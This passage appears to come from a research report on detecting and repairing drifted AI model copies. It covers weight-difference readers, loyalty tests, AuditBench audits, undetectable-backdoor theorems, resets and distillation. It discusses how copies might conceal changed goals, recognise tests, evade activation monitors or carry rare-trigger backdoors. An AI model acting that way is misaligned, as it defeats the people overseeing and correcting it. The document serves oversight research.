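The other examples came from 17,184 weight differences, half of which taught the model a fact and half a behaviour. The questions gave no hint of the subject. For each of 200 new weight differences, the Reader produced 100 descriptions, and Chen and colleagues counted a success if at least one was correct. The Reader succeeded for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts.

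These figures are worse than the earlier ones, but the test was stricter. A correct description had to contain the complete fact or behaviour, including any necessary qualification, and the behaviours covered seven broad categories. Still, a verifier would not know which of the 100 descriptions to believe. The loss on the control examples fell quickly during training, which suggests that the Reader learned the standard answer for them. Chen and colleagues give no rate of false reports on new controls, so it is unclear whether the precaution worked.

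A further test shows that the Reader used the particular weight difference it received. Chen and colleagues measured how probable the correct description was with the right weight difference, with another of the same type, and with none. On average, each token of the description was about 25% more probable with the right weight difference than with none, and about 13% more probable than with another of the same type. A good part of the benefit therefore came from having any genuine weight difference.

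The Reader can also work in the opposite direction, from a description to a change in the weights. Chen and colleagues wrote a sentence claiming that an update had taught the model a certain behaviour, then calculated how the Reader's weights would have to change to make that sentence more probable. As the Reader began with the same weights as the original Qwen model, they could apply the result to the original:

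W′ = W − α × g

Here W is the selected weights of the original model, W′ is their new values, g is the gradient of −log p(sentence) with respect to the corresponding weights of the Reader, and α sets the size of the step. The edits for the mathematics and tool-use tests changed only 0.1% of the rows in the weight matrices. When the sentence described careful use of software tools, the model's score on a tool-use test rose from 41.69% to 44.60%. Putting the same sentence in the model's instructions instead gave 42.75%. In mathematics, the model went back over its earlier reasoning about twice as often, but its accuracy barely changed.

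One safety test used the gradients to choose 0.5% of the rows and set them to zero. The original model refused 57.9% of harmful requests. The edited model refused 64.1% when the sentence described keeping safety boundaries and 55.4% when it described relaxing them. Gradients from the untrained Qwen model did not separate the two aims in this way, so the Reader's training contributed to the result.

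An operator might hope to repair a diverged copy this way, by describing the original goal in words and adjusting the copy's weights towards the description. But Chen and colleagues edited only the original model, and the effects on refusals were modest. The repair would also depend on who wrote the description, since a copy trying to spread its new goal to the others could use the same procedure.

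### Self-knowledge or translation

It is tempting to say that a model with such an adapter knows what has changed in it. It may instead have learned to translate certain patterns in its weights or activations into words, as a doctor learns to read an X-ray, without any special access to itself. Goel and colleagues point out that for additive changes the two descriptions fit the same calculation:

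(M + δ) + A = (M + A) + δ

Adding an adapter to a changed model gives the same weights as adding the changed model's weight difference to an interpreter made from the base model and the adapter. The output is therefore the same whether we treat it as the changed model describing itself or as the interpreter describing another model's weight difference.

Evidence suggests that the changed model already contains information about what changed before anyone attaches an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues trained a much smaller adapter, which altered a single layer in the simplest possible way, and it achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They also examined a version of Qwen that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. When it answered a general question about itself, words related to these warnings appeared in its middle layers but faded before reaching the output. With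 the adapter attached, the words lasted long enough to appear in the answer. The adapter seems mainly to let the model express information that it otherwise wouldn't.

That does not settle whether the model has knowledge of itself. Under a strict definition that Shenoy and colleagues take from earlier work, introspection requires access to facts that the model could not have derived from its training data alone, and they do not claim that their adapters meet it. Yoshida and colleagues also found that a probe was often about as accurate as the adapters. The probe was only a classifier reading the same activations from outside, so a correct label does not prove that the model has access that an outside observer lacks.

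Error rates matter more to a verifier than the philosophical question. A report is useful if the method has been right often enough about similar changes, however it produces its reports. But how it produces them affects how far to trust it on unfamiliar changes. If the adapter has learned a translation from examples, it will be least reliable on changes unlike those examples, and the invented passwords and medical advice suggest that this happens. A new goal in a copy might well be such a change.

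The changed weights also help produce the report, whether the verifier attaches an adapter to the copy or adds the copy's weight difference to a Reader, so the report is not independent evidence. In principle, training could have changed how the copy responds to being read as well as how it behaves. The adapter often got the AuditBench models to report behaviour they had learned to deny in conversation, but those models had not been trained to resist the adapter.

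### Why an adapter may stop working

An adapter trained for one checkpoint relies on activations keeping roughly the same meanings in later versions. That assumption becomes less safe as a copy learns more. None of the four studies tested an adapter on a model that had gone through long and varied further training, but Goel and colleagues have some evidence on larger changes.

The adapter was trained on very simple weight differences, which had only one part per matrix in the decomposition that Zhong and Raghunathan use. It worked equally well on differences with up to 64 parts. When fine-tuning could change the matrices without this limit, the average score for Qwen3-4B dropped from 4.76 to 2.75, and 43% of its answers received the lowest mark. These versions had still learned their topics, which were easy to guess from their ordinary answers when the questions included the secret code.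 The score for Gemma3-4B fell only from 4.82 to 4.58, so the size of the drop depends on the model. Each of these versions had learned a single topic from 270 examples, a tiny change compared with what a year's work could produce.

The delta-aware design might cope better because it handles the change separately from the base model, but Yoshida and colleagues tested it only on small added adapters. A copy that had changed in many ways would pose another problem, as the model with 52 habits did, even if its activations kept their meanings.

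An operator could avoid long gaps by regularly choosing a new shared checkpoint and training a new adapter for it. Each round would require hundreds of altered versions, although the finished adapter would work on any number of copies and take little compute to run on each. Changing checkpoints would also make older drift harder to find, because any change missed before the new checkpoint would become part of the baseline for the next adapter. Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters on two AuditBench behaviours. The adapters reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the model acquired them after the point from which the adapter was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had them.

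## Behavioural tests and copies that conceal a change

A verifier can also put a copy in situations that should reveal its goals and watch what it does. Unlike comparing weights, this can detect divergence whatever caused it. If a copy's goals have shifted because of something it read, the verifier can duplicate the copy together with its context and test the duplicate. But a copy that behaves well in a test may still behave badly at work, because the test left out the situations in which it misbehaves or because the copy recognised that it was being tested.

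### Loyalty tests

Forethought describes several occasions for testing. When many copies need to learn important information, an institution could give it to a few first and check that their goals haven't changed before telling the rest. It could also test any copy that a supervisor suspects and any modified copy about to replace the current ones.

The most obvious test simulates a situation that the copy might face. Forethought suggests running many more tests of high-stakes situations than of ordinary ones. In a high-stakes test, the copy might see suspicious behaviour that it ought to report, or have a pivotal role in a crisis. Such situations are so rare that a verifier who only watched the copy's daily work might wait years to see one.

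A copy's behaviour is harder to judge when the copy has learned things the verifier hasn't. Suppose a copy has spent a year designing power stations. Forethought proposes that other copies that have spent much less time on the subject approve each new design or insight. They could question the experienced copy at length and work through parts of its reasoning. They couldn't always tell whether a decision was the best one, but they might stop the copy from doing anything catastrophic.

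One reason to keep these verifiers less informed is that an argument that changed the experienced copy's goals may also change the goals of a verifier who studies it closely. Forethought responds that even a few testers who remain unaffected and suspect what has happened can raise the alarm, and the institution can then reset both the tested copy and the testers. This fails if the argument persuades every tester, which is more likely when they are all copies with the same fault.

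Testing is easier if one central source interprets the institution's goal. The verifier can ask the copy what the source would say about a case, compare the prediction with the source's actual answer, and then see whether the copy follows that answer. If the copy predicts wrongly, it may only need better information, but if it predicts correctly and then does something else, it has probably stopped serving the goal.

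Thorough tests could be expensive, especially simulations that last for years. Forethought therefore proposes starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results, or what the institution already knows about the copy, suggest danger. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has diverged, and a cheap test flags 90% of those copies and 5% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the flagged copies would have diverged, but the institution would need the expensive test for only about 5% of all its copies. But a copy trying to hide its goals only has to get past the cheap test. An institution worried about this would also have to give the expensive test to some unflagged copies, chosen at random.

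### Whether equal ability favours the verifier

A copy that has drifted may not know it, in which case it has no reason to behave differently in a test. To conceal a change, a copy has to realise that its goals differ from the original ones, expect the verifier to act on the difference, and recognise when it is being tested.

Forethought argues that a copy no more capable than its testers would struggle to recognise a test. The testers could also notice any flaw that revealed a simulation to the copy. Knowing how a copy might detect a test, they could design tests that left it unsure. And if the copy chose an action to harm the institution, the testers could understand the harm.

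This argument is weaker for a copy that has worked for a long time. It began with the same abilities as the testers, but it may have since learned details that they would get wrong, such as how a particular client writes. The testers have to remove every such clue, because the copy needs only one to recognise a test.

Testers can save a copy's state and rerun it from that point thousands of times with small changes. The copy remembers none of the other runs, so it can't learn from them what the tests look like. Forethought compares this to studying a person's motives by talking to thousands of digital copies of that person, some relaxed, some under stress and some after years in a simulated environment. Forethought expects that this alone would give an excellent understanding of what the person wants.

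A copy that can't tell a test from a real situation might still risk acting disloyally. It would have more reason to do so when the potential gain was large, so the verifier should simulate the situations in which a disloyal copy could gain most.

The testers and the systems they test are equally capable only as long as the institution keeps the same AI technology. If the institution wants to build stronger systems, Forethought suggests making each new one only slightly more capable than its testers. Several testers with more computing power could then check each of the new system's decisions, in the hope that together they would be more capable than it.

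### Inputs that the verifier cannot produce

Forethought concedes that equal ability doesn't help with inputs that are easy to recognise but infeasible to produce. The standard example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone given the primes can check them with a single multiplication, but finding them is far beyond present computers. A copy could behave well until it saw those primes, and no test would expose it because the testers couldn't find them either.

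The example is contrived, but a long history poses a somewhat similar problem for testers. A copy that has worked for a year has a record of thousands of messages, files and results that fit together. Testers could in principle fake such a record, but it would take a lot of work. A copy that misbehaved only after a year of consistent experience might never do so in a test. Frequent resets would help, because testers could then concentrate on short histories.

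Forethought also suggests supervising a copy whenever it receives an input that is recognisably unlike anything the testers could have produced. A supervisor could recognise the factors of RSA-2048 as easily as the copy could. But the copy could have chosen any of countless other puzzles, and the supervisor would have to notice that an ordinary-looking number solved one of them.

The remaining proposal is to look inside the copy during the test. Forethought treats it as a warning sign if the copy is trying to work out whether the situation is real. Testers might also change the copy's beliefs directly and see what it does when convinced that nobody is testing it. Both would require reading a copy's thoughts far more exactly than present methods of comparing activations allow. Training can also teach a model to evade monitors that read its activations.

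### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a copy would fail in a fraction *p* of the situations it meets at work. If the verifier draws *n* test situations independently and at random from the same kind of work, the chance that the copy passes them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A copy that fails in 10% of situations has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests. To turn this into a bound, the verifier chooses a small probability α and finds the failure rate at which a perfect score would be that unlikely:

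(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If the copy passes every test, the verifier can say with confidence 1 − α that its failure rate is below this value. For 50 tests and 99% confidence (α = 0.01), the bound is 8.8%. When the bound is small, it is close to ln(1/α)/n, or about 4.6 divided by the number of tests at 99% confidence.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 99% confidence |
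|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 50 | 8.8% |
| 500 | 0.9% |
| 4.6 million | one in a million |
| 4.6 billion | one in a billion |

At a minute each, 4.6 billion tests would take one machine almost 8,800 years, or 10,000 machines between ten and eleven months. Even then, copies that together made a billion decisions a day could fail about once a day.

The 99% means that a copy with a failure rate of 8.8% or more would pass all 50 tests at most 1% of the time. An operator with 1,000 copies that each failed in 8.8% of situations should expect about ten to pass every test. The 99% is not the probability that a copy that has passed is below the bound, because that also depends on how common diverged copies are.

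*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) derives the same bound but uses it to check that an AI agent is running its declared model. A verifier reruns that model on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the agent's. The paper's table of bounds gives 8.9% for 50 tests, where the formula gives 8.8%, but the other values in the table agree with the formula.

Comparing outputs in this way shows whether two models produce similar text, which is a poor guide to whether two copies have the same goals. Even a single model often produces different text when it answers again. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, but those from Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169, only slightly above the average of 0.114 for answers from different providers' models. Zhou therefore combines four measures of similarity and flags an answer that falls short on any of them.

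Useful learning also changes a copy's answers, so somebody has to judge whether each action serves the original goals. Errors in that judgement weaken the limit that the tests place on the copy's failure rate. If the judge recognises only half of all failures, a perfect score on 50 tests rules out only failure rates above about 18%, instead of those above 8.8%.

### When the tests differ from the work

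The bound holds only if the tests are a representative sample of the copy's work. Fifty reworded versions of one dilemma provide little more evidence than a single test. If the copy moves to a new kind of job, or learns something that changes its goals, its old results no longer apply. A copy that could recognise every test might pass any number of them and still fail in every real situation.

Zhou describes the bound as a safety certificate. An adversary who alters a model must either keep it close to the original on all but a small fraction of inputs, which limits the damage, or risk being caught. This argument is reasonable when each failure does about equal harm. But a copy that runs a power station could do enormous damage with a single decision, and the bound weights that decision the same as any other.

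Testing the dangerous situations separately is much more efficient. Suppose one decision in a million gives a copy an opportunity to disable its supervision. A random sample of 500 decisions would almost certainly include no such opportunity. But if the copy behaved well in 460 realistic simulations of one, the verifier could be 99% confident that the copy would take fewer than 1% of these opportunities, or less than one per 100 million decisions. This calculation supports Forethought's emphasis on high-stakes tests, but it applies only to the kinds of danger that the verifier has thought of.

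### Searching for an unknown behaviour

A verifier usually won't know what kind of change to test for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator could find a hidden behaviour without being told what it was. The investigator examined the 56 models that Shenoy and colleagues later used to test their adapters.

All 56 models are altered versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and each has one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter the user, for example, and some cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Half of the models learned their behaviour from transcripts of conversations that showed it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers used a weaker method to train half of the models not to admit to their behaviour, and a stronger method to train the rest.

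The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made 10 guesses. As in the adapter tests, it succeeded if at least one guess was correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The best tools made the model produce text outside its usual role. In text completion, the model continues text that isn't part of a conversation. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. These tools helped only when a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts.

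| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

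Having a model write the user's messages can expose behaviour that an investigator rarely finds in ordinary chat. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When it had the models write users' messages, they invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts.

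How a model had been trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training. On those models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. The lower figure may be the better guide to working copies, because a copy would learn mainly from what it had done, which is closer to the transcripts than to documents about itself.

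How much tools that read or altered the models' activations helped also depended on how the models had been trained. On the easiest group, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3 to 4 points worse than ordinary chat. It isn't clear why they became less useful, since that training targeted what the models said, not these tools.

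### Why a good tool may not help

Some tools produced good evidence in standalone tests but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the explanation is that the investigator underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the investigator never used text completion. When it could write the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. The helper did this work for the investigator by generating many different inputs.

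Other tools distracted the investigator from questions it would otherwise have asked. Petri had tested each model in advance, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 conversations that looked most worrying or strange. With these summaries, it recognised models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. When the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these runs it pursued problems Petri had flagged, such as a desire for self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

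The investigator could also misread the right evidence when it had it. For the models that cheated on programming problems, one tool reported a feature related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the models were writing the expected results into their solutions.

A stronger investigator would probably make better use of its tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Copies could also compare the altered model with the original, which none of this investigator's tools did. But these models had narrow training, which probably makes a change easier to find, as it did in the comparisons of activations. Every model in the set had also been altered, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a change in an unchanged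 copy.

### Hidden behaviours that no practical test can find

Better investigators could still miss a concealed change. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly keep a key that lets it change the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. Random checks would show that the model was accurate but would miss behaviour that appears only on such rare inputs.

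Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any model can be altered this way so that no efficient tester without the key could find even one input on which the altered and unaltered models differ. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof covers testers that can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does.

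A tester who can read all the weights and the training data is harder to deceive. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an altered model can be indistinguishable from an honest one even to this tester, but they proved it only for certain training methods, which produce much simpler models than today's language models. These proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and statisticians believe. Nobody has extended them to the way large language models learn.

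A verifier could also check each input as it arrived, instead of trying to clear the copy in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses an original function that answers yes or no, and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
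4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

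The defender trains several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect function's answers, and has them vote on the answer to the input received. Because the misbehaviour is rare, most of the samples won't contain any of it, and the new models will tend to answer as the original would. If the vote differs from the suspect's answer, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger.

For neural networks, d is roughly the number of weights. With 10 billion weights, the guarantee covers only misbehaviour on far fewer than one input in 10 billion. Random tests find fairly common misbehaviour. A copy that failed on one input in a million would probably pass a few thousand random tests, but it would fail too often for the guarantee to apply.

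The exact version of the method is also too slow to be practical. When Christiano and colleagues limited the defender to efficient methods, they found that the defender could still win for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But for circuits in general, which are about as expressive as neural networks, the defender could do almost no better than guess. The result for circuits assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell it from another scrambled program with the same behaviour.

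Some simpler systems have a quick defence. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender can flag an input that takes the tree down an unusually long path, without running the tree on anything else. Christiano and colleagues hope that other defences based on how a system reached its answer will work for more complicated systems, but they have few examples.

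### Whether ordinary drift could hide this well

Both impossibility results assume an attacker who sets out to hide something. That attacker might be an intruder who tampered with a copy, or a misaligned copy that altered others. If a copy drifted during its work, nobody would have designed its weights to conceal the change or kept a key to it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of concealment used in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers already find networks very hard to understand. The theorems therefore do not rule out detecting ordinary drift, but nothing guarantees that a verifier would detect it.

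The encouraging result also depends on an assumption, which is that the trigger is chosen at random. This fits a fault that appears on some arbitrary input better than it fits deception. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a commentary from the Alignment Research Center, where the researchers did this work, discusses a model that behaves well whenever it sees signs that it is still in training. Its trigger would be any situation in which it concluded, through careful reasoning, that it was free to act. New models trained on its answers might develop the same reasoning, and would then vote with it instead of exposing it.

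*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a case closer to ordinary learning, in which a model acquires a hidden behaviour only from the labels on its training examples, which show it when to misbehave. If training can teach the model this rule, a verifier with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no behaviour was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. The defender couldn't reconstruct a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, but the models couldn't learn it either.

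A drifted copy may fit these conditions better than those of the earlier proofs, since it too changed by learning from examples. But Kaneko's result covers only reconstructing a rule, not discovering that one exists. The verifier must already have a representative set of inputs labelled by whether the copy misbehaves on them, and a copy that conceals its change would avoid supplying those examples. The copy's learning may also not have met the proof's conditions, for instance if its changing goals affected which tasks it took on and therefore what it learned next.

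ARC suggests that information about how the model was trained could also help. In the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. A complete training record might help in a similar way with a model that had learned to deceive. Copies of one system could keep such records for each other, although nobody has yet shown how to use one to find the situations in which a copy would turn disloyal.

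## Resetting a copy or retraining it toward a saved version

A copy whose goals have changed may pass every test its verifiers can devise, so an operator might prefer a repair that doesn't depend on finding the change. One option is to regularly replace every copy with one made from a saved state, whether or not anyone suspects a change.

### Short-lived copies of a tested mind

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed regularly replacing whole-brain emulations with fresh copies of a saved state. Copies of the same saved state start with the same motives and loyalties, so an operator can learn about all of them by testing a few. The operator gives these few exhaustive psychological tests, observes them in staged situations, and inspects their software directly. Once it trusts the saved state, it runs as many copies as it needs for a short time,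 then replaces them with fresh ones before experience can change their values.

Shulman thought that billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that never drifted from one ideology. He warned that they could maintain a permanent totalitarian state, not only a liberal constitution. Resets would also let rival countries inspect each other. If a joint team of AI inspectors was regularly reset to its saved state, neither country would have to fear that the other would use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

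The scheme works only if the tests reveal the saved state's loyalties, values change slowly compared with a copy's working life, the copies consent to deletion, and the work divides into short tasks. For a job that needs a month of study, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after the study and copying that for each task. But the emulation's values might have changed during that month, so the operator would have to test the new snapshot as thoroughly as the old one.

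Shulman also explains why copies might come to share aims even if the original cared only about its own future. Suppose the original, A, creates copies B and C and cares about both equally. A is most likely to get what it wants if B and C care about each other equally too, so it has a reason to shape them that way. This would reduce the conflict that arises when each copy's goal refers to that copy.

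### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He took Shulman to see a mind's values as a small file that any number of copies could share with almost no effort. Hanson doubted that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

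A full reset avoids much of this difficulty. It restores the whole mind, so nobody has to locate the values in it, and a reset on a fixed schedule doesn't require anyone to detect a divergence first. The operator needs to test each saved state thoroughly only once, however many copies are reset to it. Hanson's point matters more for repairs that try to remove a changed goal while keeping what the copy has learned. It probably applies to neural networks as much as to brains, since a language model's weights have no separate part for goals either.

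Hanson also argued that relying on a single version would greatly reduce innovation. The emulation that does best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If copies adapt to different tasks, they may be hard to merge into one mind that has all their adaptations.

This loss is probably smaller for language models. One set of weights can already review contracts and write programs, and an operator can give a fresh copy the documents for a new job in seconds. The operator could also keep a tested adapter for each kind of work. A reset would still erase skill that nobody can write down, such as a feel for one client's negotiating habits that a copy acquired through further training.

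Hanson partly agreed with Shulman. He expected all the workers in a given range of jobs to be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and thought they would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. He saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation, where contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits of coordination more cheaply. An operator could likewise keep one tested version for each trade, but frequent resets would then not remove the differences between versions.

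### Context, weights or both

An emulation's experiences change the simulated brain itself, so a reset erases its memories and acquired habits together. A language model's weights and context are separate, so an operator can reset either or both.

| Reset | Divergence it removes | Learning it destroys | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the context | Changes caused by what the copy has read or done | Whatever the copy learned on the job and did not write down | Changes in the weights; notes and shared memory |
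| Restore the weights | Changes caused by later training, error or tampering | Skills and knowledge from later training | The context, with anything in it that favours another goal; notes and shared memory |
| Restore both | All of these | All of these | Notes and shared memory; faults in the checkpoint; goals that refer to the copy itself |

Restoring only a copy's weights can leave a misleading history in its context. For example, some models continued GPT-4o-mini's drift after Menon and colleagues gave them its record. Clearing only the context fails if training has changed the weights, because those changes remain.

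Notes are the hardest part to deal with. A copy on a long project writes them so that its successors don't have to start again, and operators may let many copies read and add to the same notes. Suppose a copy that manages a fund has drifted towards low-emission shares and writes "the client prefers green companies" in the shared notes. A fresh copy won't know why that was written. It, and every other copy that reads the note, may take it for a fact about the client and buy the same shares.

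Deleting all the notes would remove this influence, but also most of the value of the work. The operator would lose less by recording which copy wrote each note, and when, so that everything a diverged copy wrote can be withdrawn. Fresh copies could also check claims about what the client wants against the client's own messages. Before any reset, the operator should save the copy's old state, because it may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

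### How often to reset

Forethought also recommends frequent resets, but acknowledges that an institution could not act competently if it constantly reset every system. It therefore proposes that systems that don't need much context be reset often to a tested state. Systems that have acted and learned for a long time would get less power, and relatively unchanged systems would keep as much control as possible.

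For research and engineering, Forethought suggests experiments to find the smallest change that would give a trusted system each fact or skill it needs. The institution would then test the changed system thoroughly. This partly answers Hanson's objection, since the institution would have tested specialists instead of one generalist. But it works only for skills the institution knows in advance it will need.

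The best interval between resets depends on how fast copies drift and how long they take to become useful after a reset. Suppose a copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting in any hour and needs one hour after each reset to read its instructions. With a reset every 10 hours, about one copy in 2,000 has drifted at any moment, but reading takes up a tenth of the copies' time. With a reset every 1,000 hours, reading takes up only 0.1% of their time, but about one copy in 20 has drifted. If a long history makes drift more likely, shorter runs help more than in this example.

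Contributors to AI safety forums have also suggested forbidding copies of copies. If every new copy comes from the tested state, a copy that drifts can't create others that start with its changed goals.

Forethought points out that resetting human minds in this way would raise severe ethical problems. AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If so, an institution that relied on constant resets could be a moral catastrophe. Forethought thinks it may be possible to design systems that resets don't harm, but it doesn't try to settle the question. It discusses the methods anyway, partly because unscrupulous actors might use them.

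### Retraining with the checkpoint as teacher

If a copy's learning is too valuable to throw away, the operator can try to restore only its behaviour. One way is distillation, with the changed copy as the student and the checkpoint it came from as the teacher. The teacher could write answers for the student to imitate, but in on-policy distillation it scores what the student writes:

1. The changed copy answers a prompt.
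2. The operator runs the checkpoint on the same prompt and answer, which gives the probability that the checkpoint would have assigned to each token.
3. Each token receives a penalty: log p(copy) − log p(checkpoint).
4. Training adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the average penalty.

If the copy gave a token a probability of 50% and the checkpoint would have given it 5%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over everything the copy might write is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the copy behaves just as the checkpoint would on those prompts.

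Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an experiment close to what copies would need. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned the documents but became much worse at following instructions. Mixing general chat examples into the training limited the damage. The company then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B, using general prompts unrelated to the documents.

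| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70% version had lost on instructions. The model kept its new knowledge and did better on the documents, which Thinking Machines attributes to some overlap between the two abilities. So training can sometimes restore a behaviour without erasing what a model has learned, even if nobody knows where either is stored in the weights.

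The experiment also shows how easily learning can disturb behaviour. The company wanted to teach the model facts, but the training also made the model much worse at following instructions. No mixture of documents and chat preserved its original instruction-following score. When the company trained an adapter instead of all the weights, the model learned less and still lost some of its earlier behaviour.

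Scoring the student's own answers seems to work better than giving it answers to imitate. A student that just imitates sees only the situations its teacher gets into, so it doesn't learn to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes. Thinking Machines found that, at any practical learning rate, Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions even when it was trained on its own answers. This may be because each batch of answers differs slightly, by chance, from the model's average behaviour. The first updates would then change the model a little, and after that it would be imitating answers that are no longer quite its own.

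Following instructions is much easier to measure than having the right goals, and nobody has shown that this method can reverse a change of goals. Choosing prompts would also be difficult. General prompts preserved the knowledge in this experiment, but a copy that had come to care too much about winning might show it only in negotiations. If the operator used negotiations as prompts, the checkpoint would give a low probability to every good tactic the copy had learned since the checkpoint was saved, and training would discourage those tactics along with the excessive concern for winning.

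The operator could put the copy's new information in the checkpoint's context before it scored the answers. The checkpoint would then be less likely to penalise an answer only because the facts were new to it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model's ability to learn from its context, to teach it new skills from demonstrations while it trains on its own outputs. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that a method from the same family made models specialise faster but did not stop them forgetting, and that it could collapse on inputs unlike the training data.

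Thinking Machines suggests alternating between learning new material and distilling from an earlier version, so that a model can stay up to date without losing its old behaviour. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists this among current methods and compares it to the way GLM-5, a Chinese model, deals with forgetting between stages of reinforcement learning. Each round of distillation could also correct drift in a copy before it built up. But a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger would probably survive, because the copy would not show it during distillation and so it would not be penalised.

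### Moving part of the way back

A cheaper repair needs no training. The operator keeps only a fraction λ of the weight difference:

W = W₀ + λΔW

Here W₀ is the checkpoint and ΔW is the weight difference. With λ = 1 the copy stays as it is, and with λ = 0 it returns to the checkpoint. Values in between give a partial reset, which a computer can calculate without specialised chips.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, using models from before and after the training that made them assistants. They wanted to improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Assistant training makes models overconfident, and moving the weights back towards the earlier version reduced this overconfidence. The experiments mostly moved the weights along an arc instead of the straight line in the formula, but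 the two methods gave similar results.

The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B. The safety score comes from ToxiGen, a test of whether a model produces toxic text. The last column is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A gap of 0 is ideal.

| Part of the change kept (λ) | Safety | Following instructions | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Confidence gap |
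|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assistant) | 86.4 | 77.1% | 39.8% | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2% | 41.4% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5% | 44.1% | 0.27 |
| 0 (earlier version) | 43.2 | 19.4% | 42.4% | 0.02 |

At λ = 0.5, the model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of the versions it came from. But moving the first 10% of the way back removed about 65% of the safety that assistant training had added and less than 2% of the improvement in following instructions, so an operator who checked only the instruction score would have missed the loss of safety.

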